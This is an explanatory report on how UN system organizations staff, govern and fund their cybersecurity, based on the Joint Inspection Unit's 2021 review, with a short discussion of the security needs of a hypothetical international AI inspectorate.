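# Cybersecurity capacity and funding in the UN system, and what an AI inspectorate would need

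## The UN system, its inspectors and the 2021 review

United Nations organizations run their own computer systems, which hold refugees' personal details, staff medical records, political archives and much other information that outsiders would like to read. In 2021 the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the UN system's external oversight body, published a review of how these organizations were managing their cybersecurity funding and capacity, meaning the people, authority and tools they have for protecting such systems. The review also bears on the newer question of how well an international body that inspected AI developers could keep its own secrets.

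### Many organizations, many budgets

The UN system includes the UN Secretariat, funds and programmes such as UNICEF, specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It has over 140 entities according to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026), the Secretary-General's progress report on the current reform programme, though that count includes individual departments and peacekeeping operations. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations System* explains that the 15 specialized agencies are legally independent, each with its own constitution, membership and budget. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, established the funds and programmes, but these too have their own leadership and budgets.

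States created UN bodies one at a time, as needs and crises arose. In the progress report, the Secretary-General explains that bodies founded at different times, with little contact, may have felt obliged to build their own administrative services. Computer systems developed the same way. The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat but cannot give orders to the head of WHO, who answers to that agency's own member states. The organizations also differ greatly in size. Approved budgets for 2023 were about $75 million for the International Maritime Organization, $461 million for the IAEA and $3.4 billion for the United Nations itself, excluding peacekeeping. These figures, from the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), are only roughly comparable, since some organizations count all their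 spending in the approved budget and others only administration.

Most of the money comes from assessed or voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues that each member state owes under a scale approved by a governing body. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination classifies by how much the donor restricts their use. Donors of "core" money name no specific use for it, while donors of "earmarked" money do, and usually want a separate report on how the organization spent it. According to the United Nations, the funds and programmes depend on voluntary contributions, and the specialized agencies receive both kinds.

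Most of the UN system's income is earmarked. Tamonan (2026), in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, calculated from official data that earmarked contributions made up $41.4 billion of the $68.3 billion total in 2024, and assessed contributions $13.8 billion. Assessed and core money together fell from 44% of the total in 2011 to 28% in 2024. This matters for cybersecurity because a security team serves every project, so it has to compete largely for money that donors have not tied to something else, although organizations also charge donors a percentage for support costs. States also do not always pay their dues on time. The United Nations put arrears to the Secretariat at $6.6 billion in April 2026, up from $3.4 billion in 2022.

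### What the JIU can and cannot compel

The General Assembly created the JIU as an experiment in 1966 and approved a permanent statute for it ten years later. It has 11 inspectors, no two from the same country, who serve five-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. With 21 staff in Geneva, they cover 28 organizations, and the International Organization for Migration will become the 29th on 1 January 2027, according to the Joint Inspection Unit (2026). The organizations share the cost of the inspections.

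The statute of the Joint Inspection Unit gives its inspectors "the broadest powers of investigation" into the efficiency of services and the proper use of funds. They may arrive without notice, and organizations must let them see any document relevant to their work. But the statute denies them "the power of decision". A finished report goes to the head of each organization concerned, who passes it to the governing body with comments, normally within six months if it concerns several organizations. The governing body may simply take note of the report, endorse some or all of the recommendations, ask for follow-up reports or ask the executive head to act, according to the Joint Inspection Unit's *Strengthening Oversight Through Member State Engagement*. Executive heads are obliged to carry out a recommendation only if their governing body has approved it, so the inspectors have to rely on persuasion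 for the rest.

Even the JIU's access to organizations has limits in practice. In 2021 it had already begun a review of management at the Food and Agriculture Organization when the organization's Director General asked to postpone it until spring 2024. The JIU could not commit to that date and suspended the review, as it told the General Assembly (Joint Inspection Unit, 2022).

Persuasion still works fairly often. Organizations accepted 78.8% of the recommendations that the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) issued between 2017 and 2024, and reported carrying out 81.2% of those, or about 64% of the total. The organizations enter these figures themselves, and the JIU included a check of a sample in its 2026 programme. The IAEA, the closest thing in the UN system to an arms-control inspectorate, accepted only 43.7%, the lowest share of any organization. It marked most of the rest (38.1% of the total)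 as not relevant to it and rejected only 4.6% outright, though the JIU complains that many organizations use the "not relevant" label without a clear explanation.

### How the inspectors made the review

In *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations*, Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy (2021) examined how UN bodies protect their own systems, but not the help that the UN gives governments against cybercrime. They sent two questionnaires to the participating organizations, read internal policies and audit reports, and held 45 interviews with senior officials and those in charge of technology and security. They also questioned the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which sells shared computing and security services to UN bodies at cost, and ran a focus group with the security chiefs of several city governments for comparison. Their information was current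 as of May 2021. The International Trade Centre, a small UN trade body, did not take part, so the review's totals exclude it.

The review relied largely on the organizations' assessments of themselves, which limits its findings. The inspectors did not test anyone's defences or try to rank organizations by how well they were protected. Many organizations kept no systematic count of security incidents, and those that did had no common way of counting, so their figures are hard to compare. The inspectors gave most results in aggregate to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check those results against named organizations. All the interviews took place by video because of the pandemic, and the inspectors suspected that some officials said less than they would have in person.

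Most of these weaknesses probably make the organizations' cybersecurity look better than it was. Staff who depend on good performance reports have little reason to volunteer failures, and some organizations did not tell the inspectors about major attacks that were already public. One partial cross-check comes from UNICC, which rated its UN clients from "average" to "weak" when the inspectors asked. But UNICC sells cybersecurity services, so its low marks are not neutral either.

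The inspectors made five formal recommendations:

1. The executive heads should each prepare a full report on their organization's cybersecurity by 2022 and present it to their governing body.
2. The governing bodies should consider those reports and give guidance on further improvements.
3. The director of UNICC should seek to set up, by the end of 2022, a trust fund through which donors could pay for shared security services.
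4. The General Assembly should take note of the proposed fund, no later than its session of 2022–23, and invite member states to contribute.
5. The Secretary-General should report to the General Assembly, no later than its session of 2023–24, on bringing physical security and cybersecurity closer together, including the possible role of the UN's Department of Safety and Security.

The body of the text contains another 35 recommendations, all informal, including a careful review of ageing software in each organization. The five formal recommendations are mild. Two call for reports and a third calls for governing bodies to read some of those reports. None sets a minimum budget, a staffing level or a security baseline (the minimum protections every organization must have). That may have been realistic, given the JIU's limited power to compel action.

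### What there is to protect, and from whom

No definition of cybersecurity is universally accepted, so the inspectors adopted the one used by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. It is a long list of tools, policies, training and practices meant to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability. Many organizations prefer the older term "information security", which also covers information on paper. The two terms overlap so much that the inspectors saw no need to harmonize them.

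Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. A UN refugee database loses confidentiality when an intruder copies the names and whereabouts of people who have fled a government. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority. An intruder who changed a measurement in an IAEA inspection file could make the file worthless or lead the agency to accuse or clear the wrong state, even if the file was never stolen. Availability means that those who need the data can access it. A food agency loses availability if an intruder locks its list of recipients on the morning of a distribution, even if the intruder never read the list. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why a count of stolen files is a poor measure of harm.

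UN bodies hold information that attackers want. Flores Callejas and colleagues mention personal data on vulnerable people, medical records, intellectual property, historical and political archives, and politically sensitive material that touches international security or national economic interests. Organizations with the most sensitive information tended to improve their defences earlier, while those with uncontroversial mandates moved more slowly. Some people attack the UN for reasons other than data, either to gain fame by hitting a prominent target or because they oppose its values.

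The review names six kinds of attacker:

- hackers, who break in for fame or the thrill of it;
- hacktivists, who do so for a political or ideological cause;
- cybercriminals, from small outfits to organized networks, who commit fraud, theft and extortion;
- industrial spies, who seek trade secrets or try to sabotage a competitor;
- states and the groups they sponsor, which have the most resources and are hard to detect or trace;
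- insiders, a group that covers the disgruntled employee and also the badly trained one who does damage by accident.

The categories overlap in practice, because some criminals hire out their skills and a state can recruit an insider. UN organizations often cannot tell which kind of attacker they face. Officials told the inspectors that they lacked the means to trace attacks reliably and mostly did not try, preferring to spend on prevention and response.

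International agreements make a UN organization's archives inviolable, and the UN's Office of Legal Affairs confirmed to the inspectors that this protection extends to electronic data. States, and host countries in particular, therefore have a legal duty to protect UN systems from attack. These governments also sit on the organizations' governing bodies and pay dues, yet some of them may be among the intruders.

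### An AI inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checked whether states and companies were keeping an agreement on AI. None exists as of December 2026, so any account of its work is tentative. If the agreement limited the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, developers would declare their data centres, chips and training runs. Inspectors would visit and compare what they saw with the declarations, and a few employees might tell them in confidence that a declaration was false.

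An AI inspectorate would hold declarations, inspectors' findings, technical data about models and chips, and the names of its sources. A rival company or government would want the technical data. A state in breach of the agreement would want to read the findings before anyone else, or secretly change them. If the names leaked, sources could lose their jobs and, in some countries, their freedom. The inspectorate would hold less technical data if its inspectors examined models on developers' premises and took away only their conclusions.

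An AI inspectorate would probably be in a similar position to UN bodies today. Member states would pay for it, vote on its budget and supply its staff, and some would have strong reasons to spy on it. The UN record is relevant because it shows how a few dozen organizations in roughly that position have staffed and funded their cybersecurity.

But the inspectorate need not be a UN body. A small group of states could found it by treaty, with its own scale of dues and its own secrecy rules, and it could build its systems from scratch, without decades of ageing software or network links to sister agencies. In those respects, the UN record may overstate the difficulties an inspectorate would face. It may also understate the threat, because most UN organizations hold nothing that a major intelligence service would make its greatest effort to obtain, while an inspectorate that knew early who was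 breaking an AI agreement might well hold such information. The IAEA is the nearest comparison for that threat, but the review reports mostly in aggregate, so it reveals little about the IAEA's own cybersecurity.

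## Capacity: people, authority and tools

An organization needs cybersecurity capacity to prevent attacks, detect those that get through, respond to them and recover afterwards. These tasks take people, authority and tools together. Suppose someone in a field office types a password into a fake login page late on a Friday. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, may stop the thief. If it doesn't, software that collects login records may flag a session from an unfamiliar country, but someone has to be on duty to act on the alert. That person needs the authority to block the account at once, even if it belongs to a director. If the thief has already damaged files, the organization also needs backups and staff who have practised restoring them.

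### Maturity, certification and protection

A mature organization has well-developed, regular procedures, such as scheduled risk reviews and a tested plan for incidents, rather than improvising. Flores Callejas and colleagues found that maturity varied greatly across the UN system, partly because organizations had spent years choosing software and suppliers without coordination. Of 27 organizations, 24 listed cybersecurity in their register of major risks, and 20 of those rated the risk as high. But audit committees complained that the countermeasures in such registers were often already in place, so organizations were setting themselves goals they had already met.

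Certification is an outside auditor's confirmation that an organization meets a published standard. The usual standard in the UN system is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Most organizations were certified, planned to be, or followed the standard without seeking certification. Each organization records which of the standard's safeguards are relevant to it, so two certified organizations may protect themselves quite differently. Supporters value the independent audit that certification requires every year. Critics told the inspectors that certification was expensive and that its emphasis on formal compliance could encourage organizations to report what looked good.

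Neither maturity nor a certificate establishes how well an organization's defences would hold against an attacker. Penetration testing checks this more directly, by hiring experts to break into the organization's systems using real attackers' methods. Several UN organizations do this, and one had the hired attackers and its own defenders discuss fixes during the exercise. The inspectors published no results from these tests, so their review is mainly evidence about capacity and maturity.

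Organizations rated themselves, from weak to very strong, on identifying what needs protection and on preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. Most rated their response to attacks as average, and only a third called it strong or very strong. There was no common benchmark, so one organization's "average" might be another's "weak". Even these self-ratings did not show a strong system overall, and UNICC rated its clients lower still.

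### Staff

As of January 2021, at least 16 organizations had dedicated cybersecurity staff, ranging from a single officer, sometimes assigned only part-time, to a whole unit under a chief information security officer (CISO), the official responsible for protecting the organization against cyberattack. In 10 other organizations, general IT staff handled security alongside their other duties. The inspectors considered the cybersecurity function "nascent at most" in four organizations.

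Even the figure of 16 is somewhat high, because it includes the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which was still recruiting a CISO and relied on its IT department in the meantime. In November 2021 the Joint Inspection Unit's *JIU and DMSPC co-host event on Cybersecurity* listed Tima Soni as CISO of both UNFPA and UNICC. UNFPA was one of six organizations then buying a UNICC service sometimes called "CISO as a service".

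The inspectors recommended this service as an alternative for organizations that could not yet set up their own security function. But four of its six existing clients (UNFPA, UNICEF, the Food and Agriculture Organization and UNESCO) were among the 16 organizations that already had dedicated security staff. The other two, the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and the World Meteorological Organization, were among the 10 that relied on general IT staff.

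Lack of money is one reason for thin staffing, but officials also pointed to a worldwide shortage of experienced specialists. Many organizations filled gaps with consultants and contractors. Flores Callejas and colleagues preferred permanent staff where possible, because temporary staff bring additional risks and an organization has less power to enforce its rules on them. They also suspected that differences in staffing reflected each organization's constraints more than deliberate choice. That seems plausible, since an organization would probably not choose to have only one part-time officer.

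Ordinary employees matter too, because attackers increasingly try to trick people instead of breaking through technical defences. Organizations test their staff with fake phishing messages, which imitate the emails attackers use to steal passwords. Security officers generally found that fewer people fell for the messages after repeated campaigns. Some considered it acceptable if about 5% of the workforce still did. In an organization of 2,000, that would be 100 people, and an attacker may need only one of them. Training can therefore reduce break-ins, but the organization still needs ways to notice and contain the ones that happen.

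### Tools

Most organizations had firewalls or other systems for blocking intruders, and two thirds had tools for monitoring their networks. Thirteen had a central system for collecting security logs, the records that computers keep of logins, errors and other events. Such a system can reveal an attack that no single computer's log would show. For example, one failed login on each of 50 computers could indicate an attack, though each would look like a typing error on its own. Without a central system, staff have to compare logs by hand to find such patterns.

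Laptops and phones were a weaker point. About a third of the organizations neither managed nor protected mobile devices centrally, though a few were introducing systems to do so. In seven organizations, field offices managed devices in their own way. Without central management, a security team may not know which phones hold official email or whether their software is up to date. Only two organizations mentioned encrypting devices, which makes the contents of a stolen laptop unreadable without the key. Others may have done so without mentioning it, since some answers were much more detailed than others.

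Organizations also differed in how often they looked for known flaws in their software. More than half had some system for finding and fixing them, but several checked only once a year or less. A flaw that becomes public the day after an annual check could stay unfixed for most of a year. Four organizations, including the World Food Programme and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), listed continuous checking as one of their good practices. Several organizations ranked fixing flaws among the largest costs of their security programmes.

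All these figures are more than five years old and date from just after the pandemic forced UN staff to work from home, often on their own computers. This shift created new weaknesses but also pushed most organizations to require a second login step for remote access. Security tools and attackers' methods have both probably improved since then.

Another problem is "shadow IT", the software and online services that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. A project team might open a free file-sharing account because the official system is too slow. However good its tools are, a security team cannot fix or monitor a service it does not know exists. But shadow IT can also be a sign of healthy innovation, so the inspectors suggested giving staff safe places to experiment rather than simply forbidding it.

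### The security chief's place and authority

A CISO's job includes writing rules, investigating breaches and advising other departments on their risks, so it depends on cooperation from people the CISO does not manage. Few of the policies the inspectors read set out specific penalties for breaking security rules, and organizations rarely enforced the penalties that did exist. One exception was the IAEA, which temporarily withdrew a careless user's access to its information systems after repeated warnings. The inspectors thought this worked partly because the executive head explicitly supported it.

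In most organizations the person responsible for security was fairly low in the hierarchy. Where there was a dedicated unit, its head usually held a post at P-4 or P-5, professional grades below director. In 23 of the 26 organizations that the inspectors listed, security staff reported to the head of IT or an equivalent official. The exceptions were ICAO, the UN Office for Project Services and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where security came under senior officials for administration or finance rather than directly under the executive head.

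The case for taking the CISO out of the IT department can be set out in steps:

1. The head of IT cares mainly about cost, efficiency and speed of delivery, while the CISO cares mainly about risk.
2. Security measures often add cost or cause delay.
3. When these aims conflict, the head of IT has a reason to decide against the safer option.
4. A CISO who reports to the head of IT cannot easily take the disagreement to anyone higher.
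5. The executive head may therefore never hear of it, and the organization runs a risk that nobody at the top chose to accept.

The inspectors themselves described the difference in priorities and called the potential conflict of interest "evident". The claim that security gets in the way of other aims also has good support. One CISO told the inspectors that colleagues often saw security rules as an obstacle to fast delivery. The argument does not assume bad faith. A head of IT who postpones a security update to keep the payroll system running may sincerely believe, perhaps rightly, that this is best for the organization.

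Step 4 of the argument is the most open to challenge. In some organizations the CISO takes part in the corporate risk committee, and a CISO can also reach senior management through auditors or regular briefings. If the CISO uses such a route, the executive head will hear of serious disagreements regardless of the organizational chart.

Flores Callejas and colleagues largely took this view. They noted that international standards let each organization decide where to place the CISO, and that the IT department often plans and carries out the response to an attack, so separating the CISO from it could reduce efficiency. They also warned that overly cautious security staff could paralyse an organization's work. They cared mainly that the CISO could speak to executive management independently and without restriction, preferably in a committee of all the relevant departments. Executives could then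 weigh security against other aims, as they do with any such conflict.

This reply is reasonable, but it may underrate how hard it is to use such access. If the head of IT writes the CISO's appraisal and controls the security team's budget, the CISO needs some courage to ask to see the executive head about a disagreement. A regular private meeting with the executive head would help, because the CISO would not have to ask for it. A rule that only the executive head may accept a serious risk, and only in writing, would also help. Neither change would require moving anyone to another department.

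The review does not show which arrangement works better, because the inspectors did not compare results. The two organizations they praised for well-developed security committees, WIPO and ICAO, both had the CISO outside the IT department. This may mean that separation and good access tend to go together. But both organizations had other reasons to take security seriously. A major cyberattack had already forced ICAO to strengthen its defences, and WIPO handles unusually sensitive information.

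### Who watches the systems

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and coordinates the response. It combines information from the organization's own computers with outside reports of new threats. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. An organization with one part-time security officer is far from able to do this alone.

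Some UN organizations built their own centre, while others bought the service from a company or shared a centre through UNICC. In hybrid arrangements, the organization usually kept strategy and oversight while outsiders did the daily work, particularly monitoring at night and at weekends.

| Arrangement | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Faster reaction and better control of laptops and phones; staff know how the organization works | High cost; hard to keep experts on call for complex attacks, which are infrequent |
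| Outsourced | Specialized skills and current tools; easy to scale up or down | Outsiders may see sensitive data; the organization may not have vetted the supplier's staff; dependence on one supplier; less openness about incidents |
| Hybrid | Monitoring around the clock while the organization keeps oversight | Still needs enough in-house expertise to supervise the supplier |

The inspectors listed cost as an argument both for and against outsourcing. An outside centre may be cheaper than a full team of employees, but it is an additional expense for an organization that has no centre. They asked executive heads to consider setting one up and to be ready to justify their decision either way. Even a very small team that draws on IT staff elsewhere, which the inspectors suggested as an option, can make sure that someone is in charge when an alert arrives.

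A hybrid centre is probably the best choice for most UN bodies, since only a few can afford to do everything themselves. But it would be a mistake to hand over the monitoring and keep nobody who understands it, because the organization could not then tell whether its supplier was missing attacks. A few organizations use more than one centre, so that outsiders monitor ordinary systems but not particularly sensitive data. An AI inspectorate could use the same arrangement to keep its inspection findings and the names of its sources away from outsiders, but it would then have to staff at least one centre itself.

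### What became of the recommendations

The inspectors hoped recommendations 1 and 2 would draw governing bodies' attention to cybersecurity through reports that executive heads were to prepare by 2022. Only a minority of organizations had been reporting on it regularly. Few had actively involved their governing bodies, and most of those had done so only after a major attack. At a meeting in November 2021, the Joint Inspection Unit asked member states to set aside enough time for the reports, request more information where necessary and take organizations' concerns seriously, with the aim of providing the resources they needed.

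The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose definition of cybersecurity the inspectors had adopted, accepted both recommendations. ITU's *JIU Reports on United Nations system-wide issues for 2020-2021* (2021), a follow-up table from the same month, listed the work on them as not started and planned for 2022 onward, which was not late given the deadline.

Other organizations were also supportive, with reservations. In comments on the review (United Nations, 2022), some thought their regular reports to governing bodies, audit committees or technology boards might already meet the need. Organizations stressed that the new reports would be public and so should not reveal which attacks they had detected or how. They also warned that they would need more resources to follow any guidance from governing bodies.

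Each reservation is fair, but together they could leave the recommendations with very little effect. An organization could declare its existing reports sufficient, or write a new one so general that its governing body learned nothing. The inspectors had foreseen the problem of secrecy and advised executive heads to choose a suitably confidential format. But even a confidential report to member states, if detailed, might reach a government that was trying to break into the organization's systems. A workable compromise might be to give the full governing body a summary and a small expert committee a detailed briefing.

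The comments and ITU's table were written before the end of 2022. They are evidence of good intentions, but not of how many reports governing bodies eventually received or whether those reports changed anything.

The General Assembly also has an older way to give guidance, through IT strategies. In 2014 it endorsed one for the UN Secretariat that included a section on information security, which the inspectors considered a good example. It returned to the subject in *Information and communications technology strategy* (2026), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 15 April. But an IT strategy also has to cover many other things, so security may have to compete for attention with faster and cheaper services, much as it does inside an IT department.

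Recommendation 5 concerned the link between digital and physical security. A hacker who takes control of a security gate can let an attacker into a building, and stolen travel plans can show where staff will be. An intruder who walks into an unlocked server room may not need to hack anything from outside. Only two organizations had really joined the two functions. WIPO put them in one department, and ITU treated both as part of a wider emergency plan.

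The UN's Department of Safety and Security sets the rules for protecting staff and premises across the system, but its 2004 mandate does not mention cybersecurity. Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted the Secretary-General to study closer cooperation with the department on cybersecurity, and suggested training some physical security officers to analyse cyberthreats. They did not propose handing cybersecurity over to the department, which lacked the money and expertise for it.

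In their comments, the chief executives largely ruled out a larger role for the department. According to the United Nations, the Secretariat's IT office would lead on cybersecurity and the department would keep to the physical protection of staff and premises. The two would work together on "hybrid" attacks, meaning digital or physical attacks on IT systems that put people or buildings at risk. The department had also joined a new network for responding to such attacks. Some organizations feared that closer ties would lead physical security units to absorb cybersecurity.

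These arrangements would help with a hacked security gate, but they might not help if an intruder quietly copied staff travel plans over several months, because the IT office might not recognize the physical danger until somebody was hurt. The comments came well before the 2023–24 deadline for the Secretary-General's report, so they do not show whether the General Assembly received the study the inspectors asked for.

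### Audits before and after the review

Audits had changed some organizations even before 2021. UNESCO created a CISO post after an audit recommendation, while ICAO and UNFPA drew up multi-year improvement plans. Over five years, external auditors made cybersecurity-related recommendations to 16 organizations. An auditor can recommend creating a missing post and later check whether it exists, so such a recommendation is harder to evade than a request for a general report. But few internal audits had focused on cybersecurity, and many organizations complained that auditors sometimes ignored the organizations' limited resources.

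The UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), have since audited IT at the administration of the UN staff pension fund. *Audit of information and communications technology services provided by third-parties* (2025) resulted in eight recommendations classed as "important". *Audit of information and communications technology operations* (2025), which covers the pension administration's Geneva office, resulted in six more. OIOS classed none of the 14 as "critical", its more serious category, and its public listings record none as implemented. This is weak evidence about defences, because the audits cover IT services in general and recommendations can take time to carry out.

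The UN Board of Auditors, which audits the Secretariat and many other UN bodies, found a more general threat to capacity. According to *Financial reports and audited financial statements* (2025), by the General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets (ACABQ), the UN administration ended 2024 with about $350 million in cash only because it had restricted hiring and delayed purchases. The committee did not single out cybersecurity, but such measures could easily leave a security post vacant or delay the replacement of old software. This damage would not necessarily appear in the accounts, and the Board gave all 18 entities it audited a clean opinion on their 2024 financial statements.

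## Underfunding: what the figures show

Most UN organizations told the inspectors that they had too little money to build an effective cybersecurity programme. This can mean that an organization spends less than its peers, less than its risks warrant, or less than it asked for.

These gaps can differ greatly within one organization. Suppose an agency spends $400,000 a year on cybersecurity, $50,000 more than similar organizations. A careful study of its risks would show that it needs $1 million, which is $600,000 more than it spends. Its security chief expected a request that large to be refused and asked for only $450,000, so the budget is just $50,000 below the request.

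The gap between spending and risk matters most for protection, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to judge how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Comparisons with peers or with past requests can hide underfunding, even though they look more objective. The peers may all be spending too little, and a security chief who has learned not to ask for much will appear well funded.

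### The 2018 estimate

UN bodies are often said to spend less on IT and security than other organizations of their size. Flores Callejas and colleagues illustrated the gap with an estimate from a 2018 paper by the Information Security Special Interest Group (UNISSIG), the forum where the security chiefs of UN organizations meet. By this estimate, less than 1% of UN spending goes to IT, and less than 1% of that goes to information security, "compared to an industrial average of around seven per cent".

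At these rates, an organization that spends $500 million a year would spend less than $5 million on IT and less than $50,000 on security. If the 7% is also a share of IT spending, an average company with the same IT budget would spend $350,000 on security, at least seven times as much.

But the wording is ambiguous, and the 7% could instead be the share of all spending that companies devote to IT. In that case the organization's peers would spend $35 million on IT, and the estimate would give no comparison for security. The first reading seems more natural, since the 7% comes right after the security figure. Even so, the quotation does not identify the industries behind the average, and an average for banks would be a poor guide for a food agency.

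The claim that less than 1% goes to IT is inconsistent with the Secretariat's own figures. According to the *Fourth annual progress report of the Board of Auditors* (2020), the Secretariat had IT resources of $1,376.4 million for 2018 and 2019 together, or about $688 million a year. This excludes Umoja, the software that the Secretariat uses for much of its administration. For $688 million to be less than 1% of spending, the Secretariat would have had to spend more than $68.8 billion a year, which exceeds the entire UN system's 2024 income of $68.3 billion.

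The advisory committee ACABQ gives more recent figures in *Ход осуществления стратегии в области информационно-коммуникационных технологий для Организации Объединенных Наций* (2026), its review of progress on the Secretariat's IT strategy. The Secretariat spent $509.1 million on IT in 2023 and $444.2 million in 2024. About $215 million of the 2023 total came from the regular budget, which excludes peacekeeping. That was roughly 6% of the $3.4 billion regular budget approved for the year.

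The security chiefs may have counted only central IT departments, or they may have been thinking mainly of aid agencies. The share of spending that goes to IT depends heavily on what else an organization buys. For example, two agencies might have the same number of staff and the same IT budget of $15 million. If one spends $300 million a year, mostly on salaries and meetings, IT takes 5%. If the other has the same costs but also hands out $2.7 billion in food, IT takes 0.5%. Their IT is equally well funded, but the second agency's may look far worse funded because its total spending includes food aid.

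The choice of IT share changes the result for the $500 million organization a great deal:

| Assumed IT share of spending | IT spending | Security at 1% of IT | Security at 7% of IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, the upper limit of the 2018 estimate | $5 million | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| 6%, as in the Secretariat's regular budget in 2023 | $30 million | $300,000 | $2.1 million |

The lowest of these security figures is hard to believe for some organizations. WIPO, for example, plans to spend 885.1 million Swiss francs over two years, according to its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*. At 1% of 1% of that, its security budget would be about 44,000 francs a year, which would hardly pay for one experienced specialist in Geneva, let alone the security programme that the inspectors praised at WIPO.

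UN bodies may devote only 1% of their IT spending to security, but no published figure confirms or rules this out. For the Secretariat in 2024, 1% would have been $4.4 million, compared with $31 million at the supposed industry rate. The inspectors asked the participating organizations what they spent on IT and cybersecurity, but could not establish a figure for the whole system. The security chiefs had reached the same conclusion at their symposium in 2018.

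People who work at the UN widely believe that it spends less on cybersecurity than comparable organizations, and they may well be right. But the 2018 estimate is too uncertain to show how much less, and it comes from officials whose departments would benefit from larger budgets.

### Why nobody knows the total

UN organizations generally do not record cybersecurity as a separate budget line. A firewall may appear under equipment, the salary of the officer who runs it under staff, and lessons on recognizing fake emails under training. Some organizations list one-off investments separately from running costs. Some pay for security from both the regular budget and voluntary contributions, which have separate accounts. In one organization, a large part of the IT money was spread across the budgets of departments that ran their own systems.

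Even with better bookkeeping, some security costs would be a matter of judgment. In the 10 organizations where general IT staff handled security alongside other duties, part of each salary was a security cost, but someone would have to decide how much. The same is true of the price of a new laptop that replaces one too old to receive security updates.

Indirect costs are even harder to count. After an attack, an organization has to restore services, fix the weaknesses that the intruder used and retrain staff, while other employees may be unable to work. These costs can be large, but organizations rarely record them as costs of poor security. A manager who saves $40,000 by postponing a backup system can point to the saving, but if an attack later keeps 500 people from working for a week, that loss may not appear in anyone's budget.

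The Secretariat has had trouble tracking even its total IT spending. In 2020 its central IT office confirmed to the UN Board of Auditors that it had no information on the IT budgets of the Secretariat's entities under their different sources of funding. The head of the office was supposed to take part in preparing those budgets but did not. By 2025, however, the office was reviewing the proposed IT budgets of 90% of entities funded from the regular budget, up from 71% in 2023, and those of all 13 peacekeeping operations it covered.

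The Secretariat still does not calculate costs by activity, and it told ACABQ that it would have to invest in reconfiguring its information systems to report IT spending better. It therefore divides the totals for 2023 and 2024 by source of funds (regular budget, political missions, peacekeeping and Umoja), which doesn't show how much was spent on security. The Secretariat also had no estimate of the total cost of its 2025–2029 IT strategy. It said it would first have to check the estimates for 103 projects.

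The Group of 77 (2026), a large bloc of developing countries, in a joint statement with China to the General Assembly's budget committee, called for consolidated reporting of IT spending and noted that the Secretariat had only partly met earlier requests for resource estimates. The Assembly had already asked to receive consolidated figures on IT budgets and spending at its next session. These figures would help, but they would show the amount for security only if it were listed separately.

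WIPO is better organized than most, but its main budget tables also have no line for cybersecurity. They divide spending by department and by expected result. Much of the cost presumably falls within the 308 million francs for administration, finance and management. In the foreword, the Director General praises WIPO's "robust cybersecurity framework", but member states cannot tell from these tables whether spending on it has risen or fallen.

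The inspectors thought that working out a system-wide total would take more effort than it was worth, because how much an organization spends is a poor guide to how well it is protected. That is a fair objection to ranking organizations by their spending, but a figure for each organization would still let its governing body notice a cut. Secrecy is not a strong reason to withhold a single annual total, because an attacker would learn little from it.

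### Does more money buy more protection?

Comparisons with industry usually serve an argument for larger budgets, which runs roughly as follows:

1. UN organizations spend less on cybersecurity than their peers.
2. Those peers spend about as much as their risks warrant.
3. More money buys more protection.
4. So UN organizations should raise their spending to the level of their peers.

The first premise is plausible but poorly measured, for the reasons above.

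The second is weaker. A company that loses its customers' data usually bears only part of the harm, so it has a reason to spend too little. Another company may spend too much after a frightening attack, or buy tools mainly to satisfy an insurer. Companies and UN bodies also face different risks. A shop that loses card numbers can often compensate its customers, but no payment can undo the harm if leaked data helps a government find people who fled from it. The industry average could therefore be far too low for the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and more than enough for a small technical body that publishes nearly all its information.

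The Secretariat's experience casts some doubt on the third premise. Its 2014 IT strategy included short-term measures to improve security, but five years later, with IT resources of nearly $700 million a year, it had not finished them. The outstanding work included classifying information assets, raising staff awareness and dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one could not easily reach the rest. The auditors linked the resulting weaknesses to a breach in Vienna in 2019. With those resources, the Secretariat could presumably have afforded the measures, so poor management was probably at least part of the problem.

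The auditors also found that the Secretariat had spent $2.28 million on software licences and desk phones for 5,441 unused user accounts. If the Secretariat devoted less than 1% of its IT resources to security, this waste equalled at least a third of a year's security spending. Closing the accounts would have saved money and improved security, because an attacker who takes over an unused account may go unnoticed by an owner who never logs in.

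Flores Callejas and colleagues took a similar view, citing the consulting firm Gartner, which holds that the amount an organization spends on cybersecurity does not reflect its level of protection. They also tried to work out what share of the IT budget should go to security, but got no meaningful results. They warned against fixating on the amount and thought organizations should worry more about where the money goes. Answers to their questionnaires suggested that organizations had no consistent way of deciding this.

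One method the inspectors liked was the Sherwood Applied Business Security Architecture, which WIPO already used. It requires an organization to link each of its needs to at least one safeguard, and each safeguard to a need. For example, if only authorized staff should be able to change bank details on the payroll, there must be a safeguard to ensure it, such as a second login step. If nobody can say which need a costly monitoring tool serves, the organization should consider dropping it. The inspectors acknowledged that the method was complex and took a lot of tailoring.

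They also suggested using free, open-source software to stretch small budgets. Some of it is among the best in its field, and it reduces dependence on a single supplier. But someone has to install and maintain it, so an organization that saves on licences may have to spend more on staff time.

### More money, but not more staff

Most organizations reported that their cybersecurity funding had increased between 2015 and 2020. Staff numbers had not risen in proportion, and the vast majority still regarded their lack of resources as an obstacle. The shortage had most affected staffing and in-house expertise, infrastructure investment, and the replacement of obsolete software. Several organizations also had trouble paying for security training, and some had to choose which groups of employees to train.

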